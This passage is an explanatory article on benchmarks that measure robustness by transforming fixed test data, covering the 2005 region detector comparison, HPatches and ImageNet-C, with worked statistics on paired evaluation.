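# Benchmarks that measure robustness by changing fixed test data in controlled ways: from image features to vision and language models

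## What a controlled-transformation benchmark is

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on the same task. Most benchmarks measure only how often a system answers correctly. A controlled-transformation benchmark also measures how much that score falls when researchers alter the test items in a known way. Researchers use this drop to measure robustness. For example, they might blur or darken photographs, or add typing errors to questions, without changing the task. The design comes from computer vision, where researchers first used it to compare programs that find matching spots in two photographs, and then to compare image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. They have since applied it to language models and to vision-language models, which take an image and a text and answer in text.

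### The five parts

A benchmark might start with 1,000 animal photographs, each labeled with the animal's correct name. These reference data stay fixed, so every system is tested on the same items and every altered version can be compared with its original.

A transformation produces a changed version of each photograph by a rule that others can repeat, such as a blur of a given width. The rule may be a few lines of code or a physical act such as moving the camera. Knowing the rule distinguishes this design from collecting harder photographs. When accuracy falls on a harder collection, nobody can be certain which of its many differences caused the drop.

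The changed version also needs a right answer, and labelling every version by hand would be slow, so designers pick rules whose effect on the answer they already know. Blurring a photo of an otter leaves the label "otter" correct, so blur is answer-preserving. If the task is to locate the otter and the rule shifts the picture ten pixels to the left, the right answer also shifts ten pixels to the left.

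Keeping the expected answer correct after the change is probably the easiest part to get wrong. Enough blur turns a photo of an otter into a brown smear. The file still labels it "otter", but no one could tell that from the picture, so a model's error on it means little. The problem is worse with text. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) describes about 560,000 tests that his group ran on three language models of an earlier generation. Each test checked whether the output behaved as it should after a known change to the input. The group then checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand, and only about 62% were real. A misspelling can produce a different word, a paraphrase can drift in meaning, and two different answers can both be acceptable.

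Severity is the set strength of the transformation, usually divided into a few ordered levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used five levels for each corruption (a transformation that lowers image quality) in their ImageNet-C benchmark. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, also used five levels but tuned them by difficulty, from nearly perfect performance down to a level at which either people or a current vision model could only guess. Such levels give little more than an order, because level 3 of fog and level 3 of blur have no common unit, and the step from level 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5.

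Last, the score compares performance on the changed items with performance on the originals, called clean accuracy. There is more than one way to make this comparison. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 80% and another from 60% to 55%. The second loses fewer percentage points (pp), but the first still gets far more of the altered photographs right. Which model is more robust depends on whether the user wants to know how much accuracy is lost or how much remains.

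### What changes and what stays the same

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it meets later. The kind at issue here is covariate shift, which Li and colleagues describe as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the relation of input X to correct answer Y, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". If the share of cats in the test rose from half to nine tenths, that would be label shift, and if people began to use "cat" for some other animal, that would be concept drift.

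Whether a transformation is a shift depends on the model's training data. Blur is new to a classifier trained only on sharp photographs, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web has had many blurred examples. The same score on the same blurred items is therefore weaker evidence that the web-trained model can handle unfamiliar images.

A system's output is invariant under a transformation if it stays the same when the input is transformed, so that f(t(x)) = f(x), where f is the system, x the item and t the transformation. The output is covariant if it changes with the input in a known way.

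*A Comparison of Affine Region Detectors* (Mikolajczyk, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2006) relies on both covariance and invariance. It compares six programs that mark out small regions of a photograph so that a computer can find the same regions in a second photograph of the scene. A circle on a wall looks like an ellipse from the side, so a region's outline has to change with the viewpoint to cover the same piece of wall. The outline is covariant, meaning that detecting a region and then warping it should give the same result as warping the photograph and then detecting the region. The descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the pattern inside the region, is invariant, meaning that it should be the same from both viewpoints. Earlier papers had often called the regions themselves invariant, which Mikolajczyk and colleagues corrected.

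Text also has both kinds. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing a word in a film review with a synonym, which should not change the verdict "positive" or "negative". Terragni mentions a covariant case, swapping two entities in an asymmetrical relation. In "Acme bought Birch", Acme is the buyer. After the swap, Acme is the company that was bought, and a model that still labels it "buyer" has failed.

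Both text examples belong to metamorphic testing, a method that the computer scientists Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for software whose correct output nobody knows in advance. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives its general form as an implication, Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ: if a stated relation holds between two or more inputs, a stated relation must hold between their outputs. The method doesn't need correct answers, which saves labelling work, but a model that gives the same wrong answer twice will pass a test for invariance. A controlled-transformation benchmark includes the correct answers, so it would count both as errors.

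### Average case and worst case

"Robust" has two formal meanings, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Let T be a set of transformations and y the right answer to item x. For answer-preserving transformations:

- average-case accuracy = the average, over items x, of the share of transformations t in T for which f(t(x)) = y
- worst-case accuracy = the share of items x for which f(t(x)) = y for every t in T

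Suppose T has ten members and each makes the model fail on a different 5% of the items. Average-case accuracy is then 95%, but worst-case accuracy is 50%, because the model fails on half the items under at least one transformation. If all ten made the model fail on the same 5%, both accuracies would be 95%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy on corrupted inputs, ideally with each corruption weighted by its real-world frequency. Nobody has good figures for those frequencies, and their own summary score weights its fifteen corruption types equally. The meaning of such an average depends on which corruptions it includes.

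Adversarial testing measures the worst case, where an attacker looks for a small change that fools a particular model on a particular item. In the version that Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) compare with the average case in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, the attacker picks the most damaging change for each item from a range of permitted changes. Finding that change is a hard optimisation problem for modern networks. A search may miss it, and the measured accuracy is then too high. Robey and colleagues propose a middle course between the average and the worst case, which tolerates failures on an item as long as the share of changes that cause them stays below a set limit.

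All the benchmarks below measure average-case robustness. Their transformations do not depend on the model under test, so the same changed items can test every model, including models built after the benchmark came out. But a good average score is weak evidence of how a model would perform against someone trying to fool it.

### The same items, before and after

Using two separate test sets to measure the effect of blur, one of sharp photographs and one of blurred photographs of other animals, could confuse that effect with a difference in difficulty between the sets. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses exams to illustrate this problem. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, B may be better, or last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point difference would be stronger evidence that B is better.

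An invented example shows how much stronger. A model classifies 1,000 photographs before and after blurring, with these results:

| | Right after blur | Wrong after blur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. The standard error says how far a measured drop of this kind would typically stray from the true one, given that the 1,000 photographs are only a sample of all the photographs one might have used. For two independent samples of n items, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is

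√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ] = √[ (0.16 + 0.1824) / 1,000 ] ≈ 1.9 pp.

For the same items tested twice, only the changed outcomes enter. With b items going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, it is

√[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n = √[ 80 − 1.6 ] / 1,000 ≈ 0.9 pp.

The 95% interval for the drop (1.96 standard errors either way) therefore runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points with pairing and from 0.4 to 7.6 without it. Separate sets would need about 4,400 photographs each to match the precision of the paired design.

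Pairing helps because items that are hard in one version of a test tend to be hard in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that pairing removes twice the covariance of the two scores from the variance of their difference, so it helps more when the two tests agree more about which items are difficult. Miller compares two models on the same questions, but the same algebra applies to one model on two versions of each question. The saving is also large on real data. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared language models with compressed versions that take fewer resources to run. Showing that two such models score within 2 points of each other typically takes 1,855 items with pairing, compared with 7,722 if the analyst treats the two runs as independent.

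The same table can be used to test whether blur does any harm, with a simple method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test leaves out the 920 items whose outcome did not change and checks whether the other 80 split evenly. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a version based on coin flips. If blur were as likely to help as to hurt, a split as lopsided as 60 to 20 would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that read breast X-rays. Shuffling the answer options, which doesn't change the correct answer, shifted outcomes significantly in one direction in seven of eight combinations of model and task. In one of those seven, accuracy fell by 24.8 points.

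In the 4-point drop, 80 photographs changed between right and wrong, for a net loss of 40. The same drop could also come from 150 losses and 110 gains, which would mean a much more erratic model (and a standard error of 1.6 pp). *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), also about shrunken models, named these changes "flips". Flips can cancel completely. Of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models still differed in which items they got right. *Instability Floors* (2026) points out that a count of flips loses the direction of change. It therefore makes sense to report both the number of flips and the change in accuracy.

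Some flips are not caused by the transformation. When Kübler and colleagues ran one language model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its scores changed because of rounding in the hardware. At that rate, about 13 of the 1,000 photographs would flip even without blur. Such flips should go about equally in both directions, so they add to the count of 80 flips but barely change the 4-point drop. The noise is larger if a model samples its answers at random, and Wang recommends averaging several answers to each question.

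Pairing also makes it easy to underestimate uncertainty. Testing 1,000 photographs at five severity levels produces 5,000 scores, but an error bar that treats those scores as independent will be too small, because there are still only 1,000 photographs. Miller gives a correction for such clusters, which tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### What the eight cases test

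The region detector benchmark by Mikolajczyk and colleagues, published in 2006, has the clearest right answers of all because they can be computed from geometry. It shows what the design can do when the output should change in a known way. ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P alter images with a program instead of a camera. They show how easy the design then becomes to carry out, and what it takes to put very different corruptions on one scale. A study of 204 image classifiers raises the question of whether scores on altered images predict performance on new, unaltered ones.

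ImageNet-ES uses real lamps and cameras, while 3D Common Corruptions accounts for the geometry of the scene. Together they test how well computed corruptions approximate physical ones. LAION-C is designed for models whose training data already contain the usual corruptions.

VLM-RobustBench still uses damaged images but asks questions about them, so it shows how the design works when the task is no longer to name an object. CheckList and GSM-Symbolic change text instead, and the test writers still know the right answer to each variant. The last example, Brittlebench, introduces the dispute over how much a harmless rewording actually changes a language model's score and how much of that change is due to the model.

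## The 2005 region detector benchmark: photographs with a known geometric relation

Region detectors mark out matching regions in two photographs, which helps computers with tasks such as joining pictures into panoramas. By 2005 several research groups had written one. Mikolajczyk and colleagues tested six detectors on the same set of photographs with the same scoring rule. The eight researchers had between them helped to develop all six. They published the comparison online in October 2005, though the journal's copyright year is 2006, and released the photographs, scoring code and detectors so that others could test later detectors in the same way.

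### Six detectors and eight sequences

The six detectors look for different things. Harris-Affine starts from corners and Hessian-Affine from blobs, and both then fit an ellipse to the surrounding pattern. The maximally stable extremal region detector (MSER) splits the photograph into light and dark at every brightness threshold and keeps the patches whose area hardly changes as the threshold moves. The edge-based detector follows two edges outwards from a corner. The intensity-based detector starts from a point that is brighter or darker than its surroundings and moves outwards until the brightness changes sharply. The salient region detector searches for ellipses that contain a wide mix of brightness values.

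On one photograph of a graffiti wall, the number of regions detected ranged from 513 for the salient region detector to 1,791 for Harris-Affine. MSER took less than a second to process the photograph, while the salient region detector took more than half an hour. To compare such different outputs, the team replaced every region with an ellipse and left each detector at its developers' default settings.

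The benchmark has eight image sequences. Each consists of a reference photograph and five more images in which one condition changes step by step, for a total of 48 images and 40 pairs to compare. Researchers still use the sequence names below.

| Change | How the team produced it | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Moved the camera from a frontal view to an angle of about 60 degrees | Graffiti (structured), Wall (textured) |
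| Zoom, with some rotation | Changed the zoom, up to a factor of about four | Boat (structured), Bark (textured) |
| Blur | Changed the focus | Bikes (structured), Trees (textured) |
| Light | Changed the camera's aperture | Leuven |
| JPEG compression | Saved the image at qualities from 40% down to 2% | UBC (structured) |

A structured scene has even areas with clear borders, like a painted wall or a building. A textured scene repeats a fine pattern, like bricks or bark. The team applied viewpoint, zoom and blur changes to one scene of each type to separate the effect of the change from that of the scene. Under zoom, the edge-based detector repeated between 28% and 60% of its regions in the structured scene, much like the other detectors, but less than 20% in the textured scene, which has few long edges to follow. Testing only the structured scene would have made the detector look reasonably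 robust to zoom. The benchmark tests light changes and JPEG compression on just one scene each, so those results are harder to generalise.

Only the JPEG images were made with software. The other seven sequences were made by changing the camera's settings or position, so their photographs also contain the small imperfections of real pictures. The control was rough by later standards. For example, closing the aperture darkens a photograph but doesn't move the shadows, as a change in lighting can. Much later, ImageNet-ES systematically varied lamps and camera settings in a laboratory.

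### Computing the right answer

Each sequence needs a rule that gives, for any spot in the reference photograph, the position of the same spot in the changed one. For a flat surface this rule is a homography, the mapping between two views of a plane. It sends the point (x, y) to the point (x′, y′) as follows:

- x′ = (h₁x + h₂y + h₃) / (h₇x + h₈y + h₉)
- y′ = (h₄x + h₅y + h₆) / (h₇x + h₈y + h₉)

Only the ratios of the nine numbers matter, which leaves eight unknowns. Each pair of matching points gives two equations, so four pairs determine the mapping, as long as no three of the points lie on one line.

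A homography fails for most ordinary scenes when the camera moves. If a photographer steps sideways in a street, a nearby lamp post shifts further across the picture than the houses behind it, and no single set of nine numbers can produce both shifts. A homography does work for a flat wall. It also works if the camera stays in place and only turns or zooms, because near and distant objects then keep their alignment. Mikolajczyk and colleagues therefore photographed either flat scenes or scenes from a fixed position.

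They estimated each homography in two steps. They matched a few points by hand, computed a rough mapping from them and used it to align the two images approximately. A standard algorithm then computed the small remaining correction from hundreds of interest points that it found and matched automatically. The combined mapping had a typical error (root mean square) of less than one pixel for every pair. The team avoided the easier method of computing the homography from the regions of one of the six detectors under test, because that detector's errors would then have affected the right answers. The mapping also remains correct when the picture is badly blurred.

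### Overlap error and repeatability

Take a region A in the reference photograph and a region B in the changed one. The homography H projects B back onto the reference photograph, where the two can be laid over each other. Their overlap error is

overlap error = 1 − (area that A and H(B) share) / (area that A and H(B) cover together).

The error ranges from 0 for identical regions to 1 for regions that do not overlap. For two circles with the same centre and radii of 30 and 27 pixels, the shared area is the smaller circle and the total area is the larger one. The error is therefore 1 − 27²/30² = 1 − 729/900 = 19%.

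Mikolajczyk and colleagues counted two regions as corresponding if the error was below 40%. This may look lenient, but they point out that a good descriptor can still match regions with an error of 50%. The score for a pair of images is then

repeatability = number of corresponding regions / number of regions in the image that has fewer.

The benchmark counts only regions in the part of the scene that both photographs show. If the detector finds 500 such regions in the reference photograph and 400 in the changed one, and 240 of them correspond, repeatability is 240/400 = 60%.

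Under this definition, a developer could raise a detector's score just by making it draw bigger regions, because large regions overlap more easily than small ones. Two circles with a radius of 10 pixels whose centres lie 5 pixels apart have an overlap error of 48% and fail the test. With a radius of 30 pixels and the same centres, the error drops to 19%. The team therefore rescaled every region in the reference photograph to a radius of 30 pixels before measuring the overlap, and applied the same factor to the corresponding region in the other photograph.

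The number of regions also matters, because a detector that covers the picture with regions will produce some correspondences by accident. Mikolajczyk and colleagues couldn't find a sensible way to make all six detectors return the same number of regions, so they reported the absolute number of correspondences next to the percentage. They also varied the number of regions for some detectors on one pair of graffiti photographs. MSER's repeatability fell from 92% with 70 regions to 68% with 350, but the order of the detectors stayed the same within the range they could test. Changing the 40% threshold or the 30-pixel radius on that pair hardly affected the order either. These results are reassuring, but they come from only one of the 40 pairs.

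### What the comparison found

Viewpoint changes were the hardest for the detectors. At an angle of 20 degrees, repeatability was between 40% and 78%, depending on the detector and the scene, and at the largest angles it fell to between 10% and 46%. MSER did best on both viewpoint scenes. Zoom was the next hardest change, and Hessian-Affine did best on it. The highest score in the comparison was 95%, under JPEG compression, where Hessian-Affine and Harris-Affine did best.

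MSER had the highest repeatability under changes of light but did clearly worse than the others on the structured blur sequence. Darkening a photograph lowers all brightness values without changing their order, so MSER finds the same patches at different thresholds. Blur smears the borders of those patches, which makes their outlines unreliable.

No detector did best in every test. The six also tended to pick out different parts of a scene, and Mikolajczyk and colleagues recommended running several at once and pooling the matches. This advice is more useful for choosing a detector than a single overall ranking, since the order depended so much on the scene. But each curve in the comparison comes from only one scene, such as a graffiti wall, so even hundreds of regions don't show how much the results would vary across similar scenes. The paper also gives no error bars.

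Mikolajczyk and colleagues plotted repeatability against the size of the change and interpreted the height and slope of each curve separately. The height at the left-hand end, where the change is small, indicates how well a detector suits the scene. The slope indicates how well it withstands the change. On the light sequence, for example, all the curves were nearly flat but lay at different heights, so the detectors differed in how many regions they could find again but hardly in how much darkening affected them. Anyone who looked only at the scores for the darkest image would have wrongly concluded that some detectors were more robust to darkening than others.

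The team ran a second test to measure whether a program could tell the regions apart, which repeatability does not measure. A brick wall, for example, may yield hundreds of perfectly repeatable regions that all look alike. The test used the descriptor from SIFT, which David Lowe had introduced in 1999, but not SIFT's detector. The descriptor represents each region as a list of 128 numbers. For each region, a program picked the region in the other photograph with the most similar list. A pick is correct if its overlap error is below 40% and lower than that of any other candidate. The matching score is the number of correct picks divided by the number of regions in the image with fewer regions.

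Most matching scores followed the repeatability scores at a slightly lower level. They were much lower on the textured blur scene, which contains many similar details. Harris-Affine and Hessian-Affine also did relatively worse on several sequences, because they often mark the same detail several times with slightly different ellipses. A match to the second-best ellipse is not counted as correct, even though that ellipse is nearly right.

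### The 2014 objection: counting the same thing twice

In *Comparing Feature Detectors*, Rey-Otero, Delbracio and Morel (2014) base a much broader criticism on this repeated marking of one detail. They imagine a detector that reports each region twice. The number of corresponding regions and the total number of regions both double, so repeatability stays the same. The copies add nothing, but every later step has twice as many regions to process. Real detectors don't make exact copies, but several of them surround one corner with a cluster of overlapping ellipses, and if one ellipse in the cluster is repeatable, its neighbours probably are too.

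Their correction gives each detection a total weight of 1, spread over the area that its descriptor covers. Where several detections overlap, only the largest weight at each pixel counts. Adding up what remains gives the number of non-redundant detections. Two detections in the same place with the same size count as one, two that don't touch count as two, and partial overlap gives something in between. Non-redundant repeatability uses this sum, taken over the repeated detections, in place of the plain count:

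non-redundant repeatability = non-redundant number of repeated detections / number of detections in the image that has fewer.

Rey-Otero and colleagues applied both scores to twelve detectors on the 2005 photographs. The table shows the scores of seven of these detectors, averaged over the eight sequences. Hessian-Laplace is a simpler version of Hessian-Affine that detects circular regions, and SURF is a faster alternative to SIFT.

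| Detector | Repeatability (%) | Non-redundant repeatability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-Laplace | 51.7 | 3.0 |
| SURF | 50.7 | 9.6 |
| Hessian-Affine | 50.2 | 3.7 |
| MSER | 44.9 | 29.8 |
| Intensity-based | 44.9 | 17.2 |
| Harris-Affine | 41.2 | 6.8 |
| SIFT | 22.9 | 8.8 |

Hessian-Laplace has the highest repeatability in the table but the lowest non-redundant score. SIFT has less than half the repeatability of Hessian-Laplace but almost three times its non-redundant score. MSER has the highest non-redundant score by a wide margin, even on the structured blur sequence where the 2005 comparison had found it weak.

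Differences in the new score can't be explained mainly by how many regions each detector finds, although many regions in one photograph are bound to overlap. SIFT averaged about 4,100 detections per image and Hessian-Laplace about 3,600, but 24% of SIFT's detections were non-redundant, compared with only 3% of Hessian-Laplace's. Correcting for overlap also reversed their order in the matching results. Hessian-Laplace's average fell from 645 correct matches per pair to 58, while SIFT's fell from 308 to 154.

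The corrected score has its own flaw, which Rey-Otero and colleagues mention, because it doesn't measure how widely the regions are spread across the picture. A detector that crowds all its regions into one corner is of little use for lining up two photographs, but its score doesn't drop as long as the regions don't overlap. The score also makes MSER look better than it would be for many purposes, since MSER found only about 670 regions per image. Rey-Otero and colleagues prefer SIFT to MSER except under severe changes of viewpoint.

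They also criticised the 30-pixel rule. Once every region has a radius of 30 pixels, two equal circles count as corresponding if their centres are up to about 12 pixels apart, whatever their original size. Two regions with a radius of 1 pixel can therefore count as the same region even with a gap of 10 pixels between them. The code that Mikolajczyk and colleagues released was stricter than their article, because it also limited the distance between centres, to 4 pixels for regions this small. Researchers who followed the article were therefore using a different score from those who ran the code, although both scores had the same name.

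### HPatches and the 2018 re-evaluation

By then the small size of the set had also become a problem. In *HPatches* (2017), Balntas, Lenc and colleagues, again including Mikolajczyk, listed five pairs of descriptors for which published studies on these same 48 images had reached opposite conclusions. For example, some studies had found the descriptor BRISK better than SIFT, while another had found the opposite.

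They traced the contradictions to choices that the benchmark had left open, such as how much of the surroundings of a detected region the descriptor should cover. On the Leuven sequence, they kept the detector and the descriptor the same and changed only the factor that sets this coverage. The matching score between the first and last images was 0.01 with a factor of 1 and 0.50 with a factor of 20. This gain comes partly from the flat scenes. On a flat wall, a larger area contains more detail to compare, but in a street it would soon include objects at other distances that move differently. Mikolajczyk and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2005.

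HPatches has 116 sequences of six images, 57 with mainly lighting changes and 59 with viewpoint changes. Balntas and colleagues estimated the homographies as in the 2005 benchmark. To compare descriptors fairly, they cut out the patches in advance, so that every descriptor works on the same ones. This removes the influence of the detector, but the patches can't be used to test detectors.

Karel Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), in *Large scale evaluation of local image feature detectors on homography datasets*, therefore went back to the 696 full images. They fixed an error in the old scoring code, which had discarded pairs of small regions as too far apart to overlap before enlarging them to the standard size. They scored each detector on its 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 strongest detections per image and averaged the four results, so that no detector could gain by reporting more. This excluded MSER,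 which doesn't rank its regions by strength. The rule equalises the number of detections but doesn't address their overlap, so it answers only part of the 2014 objection.

They also added detectors that place regions at random, which was probably their most useful addition because it shows how much of a score comes from luck. Random points reached 33.8% repeatability when the lighting changed and 12.8% when the viewpoint changed. On the old 48 images, the random points scored 24.1%, slightly above BRISK's own detector at 23.1%.

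The main question in 2018 was whether detectors that had learned from data with deep neural networks were better than those that people had designed by hand. These are some of the average repeatability scores on the HPatches images:

| Detector | Type | Light (%) | Viewpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | learned, position only | 67.5 | 41.7 |
| TCDET | learned, position and size | 64.9 | 58.7 |
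| FAST | traditional, position only | 58.0 | 38.4 |
| SURF | traditional, position and size | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SIFT's detector | traditional, position and size | 52.0 | 56.3 |
| Hessian-Affine | traditional, ellipse | 49.6 | 59.9 |

The 18-point gap between TILDE and Hessian-Affine under lighting changes exaggerates the benefit of learning. Objects stay the same size in the picture throughout those sequences, and a detector like TILDE that reports only positions can't get the size wrong. It is fairer to compare detectors of the same type. TILDE is 9.5 points ahead of FAST, and TCDET is 10.8 points ahead of SURF, so learning seems to add about ten points under lighting changes. Under viewpoint changes, TCDET is only 2.4 points ahead of SIFT's detector and slightly behind Hessian-Affine, one of the six detectors from 2005.

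HPatches is larger, but the images in each sequence have no clear order from a small change to a large one, so Lenc and Vedaldi reported averages instead of curves. An average combines how well a detector performs with how quickly its performance drops as the change grows. It can show that Hessian-Affine performs well across the set's viewpoint changes overall, but not the angle at which the detector begins to fail.

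### What researchers use it for now

The survey *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) treats the 2005 photographs as an early classic that established the standard way to test detectors and descriptors. Some researchers still use them. *Feature Point Extraction for Extra-Affine Image* (2025) uses them to test a method for strongly tilted views, but adds a second public set and new photographs with angles of up to 80 degrees, compared with up to 60 degrees in the 2005 photographs.

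A detector can also still raise its repeatability score by marking more points. *DeepDetect* (Tareen, Tareen and Yuan, 2025) reports an average repeatability of 95.8% on these photographs, far above the other detectors it tested. Its detector marks about 51% of all pixels, compared with 0.9% for SIFT at its normal settings. If a program marked 51% of the pixels at random in each of two aligned images, about 97% of its marks would lie on or directly next to a mark in the other image. A high score at that density is therefore weak evidence that the detector has found anything distinctive. Dense marks may still be useful for building detailed 3D models, one of the detector's intended uses, but repeatability is the wrong measure of that.

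Most recent work uses HPatches, often with a simpler version of repeatability that ignores the size of regions. *FPC-Net* (2025) takes 300 points per image and counts a point as repeated if the other image has one within 1, 3 or 8 pixels of the corresponding position. *Good Keypoints for the Two-View Geometry Estimation Problem* (2025) reports repeatability under changes of viewpoint, with a limit of 3 pixels, as 65.4% for the learned detector SuperPoint and 52.5% for SIFT. Lenc and Vedaldi had not tested SuperPoint, so their finding that learning hardly helps with viewpoint may be out of date, but the two results are not directly comparable because the simpler measure ignores whether SIFT estimates the size of a region correctly.

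Many researchers now care less about the regions than about what a program can do with them. The program finds points in both images, matches them and estimates a homography from the matches. Researchers use this homography to project the four corners of one image onto the other and measure how far the corners land from their true positions. *A Streamlined Attention-Based Network for Descriptor Extraction* (2026) notes that many consider this the most important measure on HPatches, because it resembles a real task. *RaCo* (2026) uses it to compare detectors on 540 image pairs, with exactly 1,024 points per image. The measure avoids much of the dispute about redundancy, since a cluster of points in one spot does little to help align the whole image.

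The best programs now score almost the same on this test. *LoMa* (2026), which presents a family of networks for matching points, reports scores that combine the share of successful pairs over all tolerances up to 3 pixels. Its lightweight network scored 67.2, the other three scored between 66.4 and 66.5, and the best earlier method in the comparison scored 66.2.

Some programs have also had an advantage from their training. Developers can easily make unlimited training images by warping photographs with random homographies. *RIPE* (2025) attributes the strong HPatches results of SiLK, a program trained this way, to the close resemblance between its warped training images and the test data. A program trained on flat, warped pictures may do well on photographs of flat walls but less well on street scenes, where the distance to each object matters.

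## ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P: computed corruptions for image classifiers

The 2005 region detector benchmark required someone to photograph a flat scene, or use a fixed camera, and carefully estimate a homography for every pair of images. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich instead used software to alter existing photographs. They wrote programs that damage each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet by a fixed rule. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 categories, such as "toucan" and "pelican". The damage is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, so they could keep the existing labels.

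ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier still gives the right answer on corrupted images, where the corruption is mostly easy to see. ImageNet-P measures how often a classifier's answer changes when an image changes only slightly.

### Fifteen corruptions at five levels

ImageNet-C contains 15 corruptions in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
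| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Weather and daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, stretching, enlargement, file compression |

Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in total. ImageNet-C applies every corruption to the same 50,000 scenes, rather than to one or two scenes as in the 2005 benchmark. Where possible, the software also varies the corruption within a severity level, for example by generating a new fog cloud for each image.

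The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the original code, with the settings for each level. These are the settings for three of the corruptions on full-size images:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Defocus blur: radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| JPEG: quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

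For Gaussian noise, the program rescales the red, green and blue values of each pixel to run from 0 to 1. It adds a separate random number to each value, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Higher severity levels use a wider curve. At level 1, about two thirds of the random numbers fall between −0.08 and 0.08, and the image looks lightly grainy. At level 5, about 19% of the values that started at 0.5 become 0 or 1.

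Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a small disc around it, because an out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light into a disc. The severity sets the disc's radius, which ranges from 3 pixels (a disc of 29 pixels) to 10 (a disc of 317). The largest disc spans almost a tenth of the image's width, which is 224 pixels.

For JPEG compression, the program saves the image at a low quality setting and opens it again. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of wave patterns, and rounds the strengths of those patterns to save space. Lower settings round more coarsely, which removes fine detail first and, at the lowest settings, makes the borders between blocks visible.

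### How well the levels work as a scale

Hendrycks and Dietterich give no procedure for choosing these settings. They show a photograph of a frog under five levels of impulse noise and describe the corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". They may have judged the levels by eye.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) confirmed that the levels are unevenly spaced. It measured the damage at each level of ImageNet-C-style corruptions with three standard metrics for the difference between two images. For some corruptions, the measured damage didn't rise steadily with the level.

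In the ImageNet-C code, some corruptions do a different kind of damage at different severity levels. Elastic distortion mostly skews and bends the whole picture at levels 1 and 2, but from level 3 onwards it mostly makes ripples a few pixels wide. "Saturate", an extra corruption that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning models, removes most of the colour at levels 1 and 2 and exaggerates it at levels 3 to 5. A classifier that does worse at level 2 than at level 3 of such a corruption therefore isn't necessarily inconsistent.

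Levels of different corruptions are even harder to compare. *AegisBench* (2026) tests programs that look for missing people in aerial photographs. At level 3, its smoke and dust corruptions reduced the contrast to almost the same value, but one detector's recall (the share of people it found) was 0.391 under one and 0.058 under the other. Matching the levels by a physical measurement would therefore not make them equally difficult.

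Hendrycks and Dietterich also released editions with smaller images, such as CIFAR-10-C, and the code uses weaker corruption settings for them. Gaussian noise at level 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10 for images 32 pixels wide, which is less than at level 2 for full-size images, so a severity level is hard to interpret without the name of the edition.

The top severity level, 5, may also damage images too much for their labels to remain fair. *SwordBench* (2026), which studies ways to adjust how vision models represent images, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman", but they did not measure how well people do on ImageNet-C, so it isn't clear how many of the classifiers' errors on the most damaged images a person would also make.

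### Compression in every image

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Every corruption in ImageNet-C therefore includes some JPEG compression, and the images in the JPEG category went through an additional round of it. The effect is probably small for most corruptions, but researchers can't separate it from the rest of the damage using the benchmark alone. They would also need undamaged images saved in exactly the same way.

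The stored files let every researcher test on identical images. Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, a copy of the project's official page, strongly recommends using them rather than rerunning the corruption code, which would produce new random noise. *AegisBench* gets the same consistency without stored files. Its code derives each image's random numbers from the image's name, the corruption and the level, so anyone can regenerate exactly the same test set.

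### What the software leaves out

In the 2005 benchmark, changes of viewpoint were harder than any other change, but ImageNet-C doesn't include them. Software can stretch or bend a photograph of a toucan, but it can't show the toucan from behind using only that photograph.

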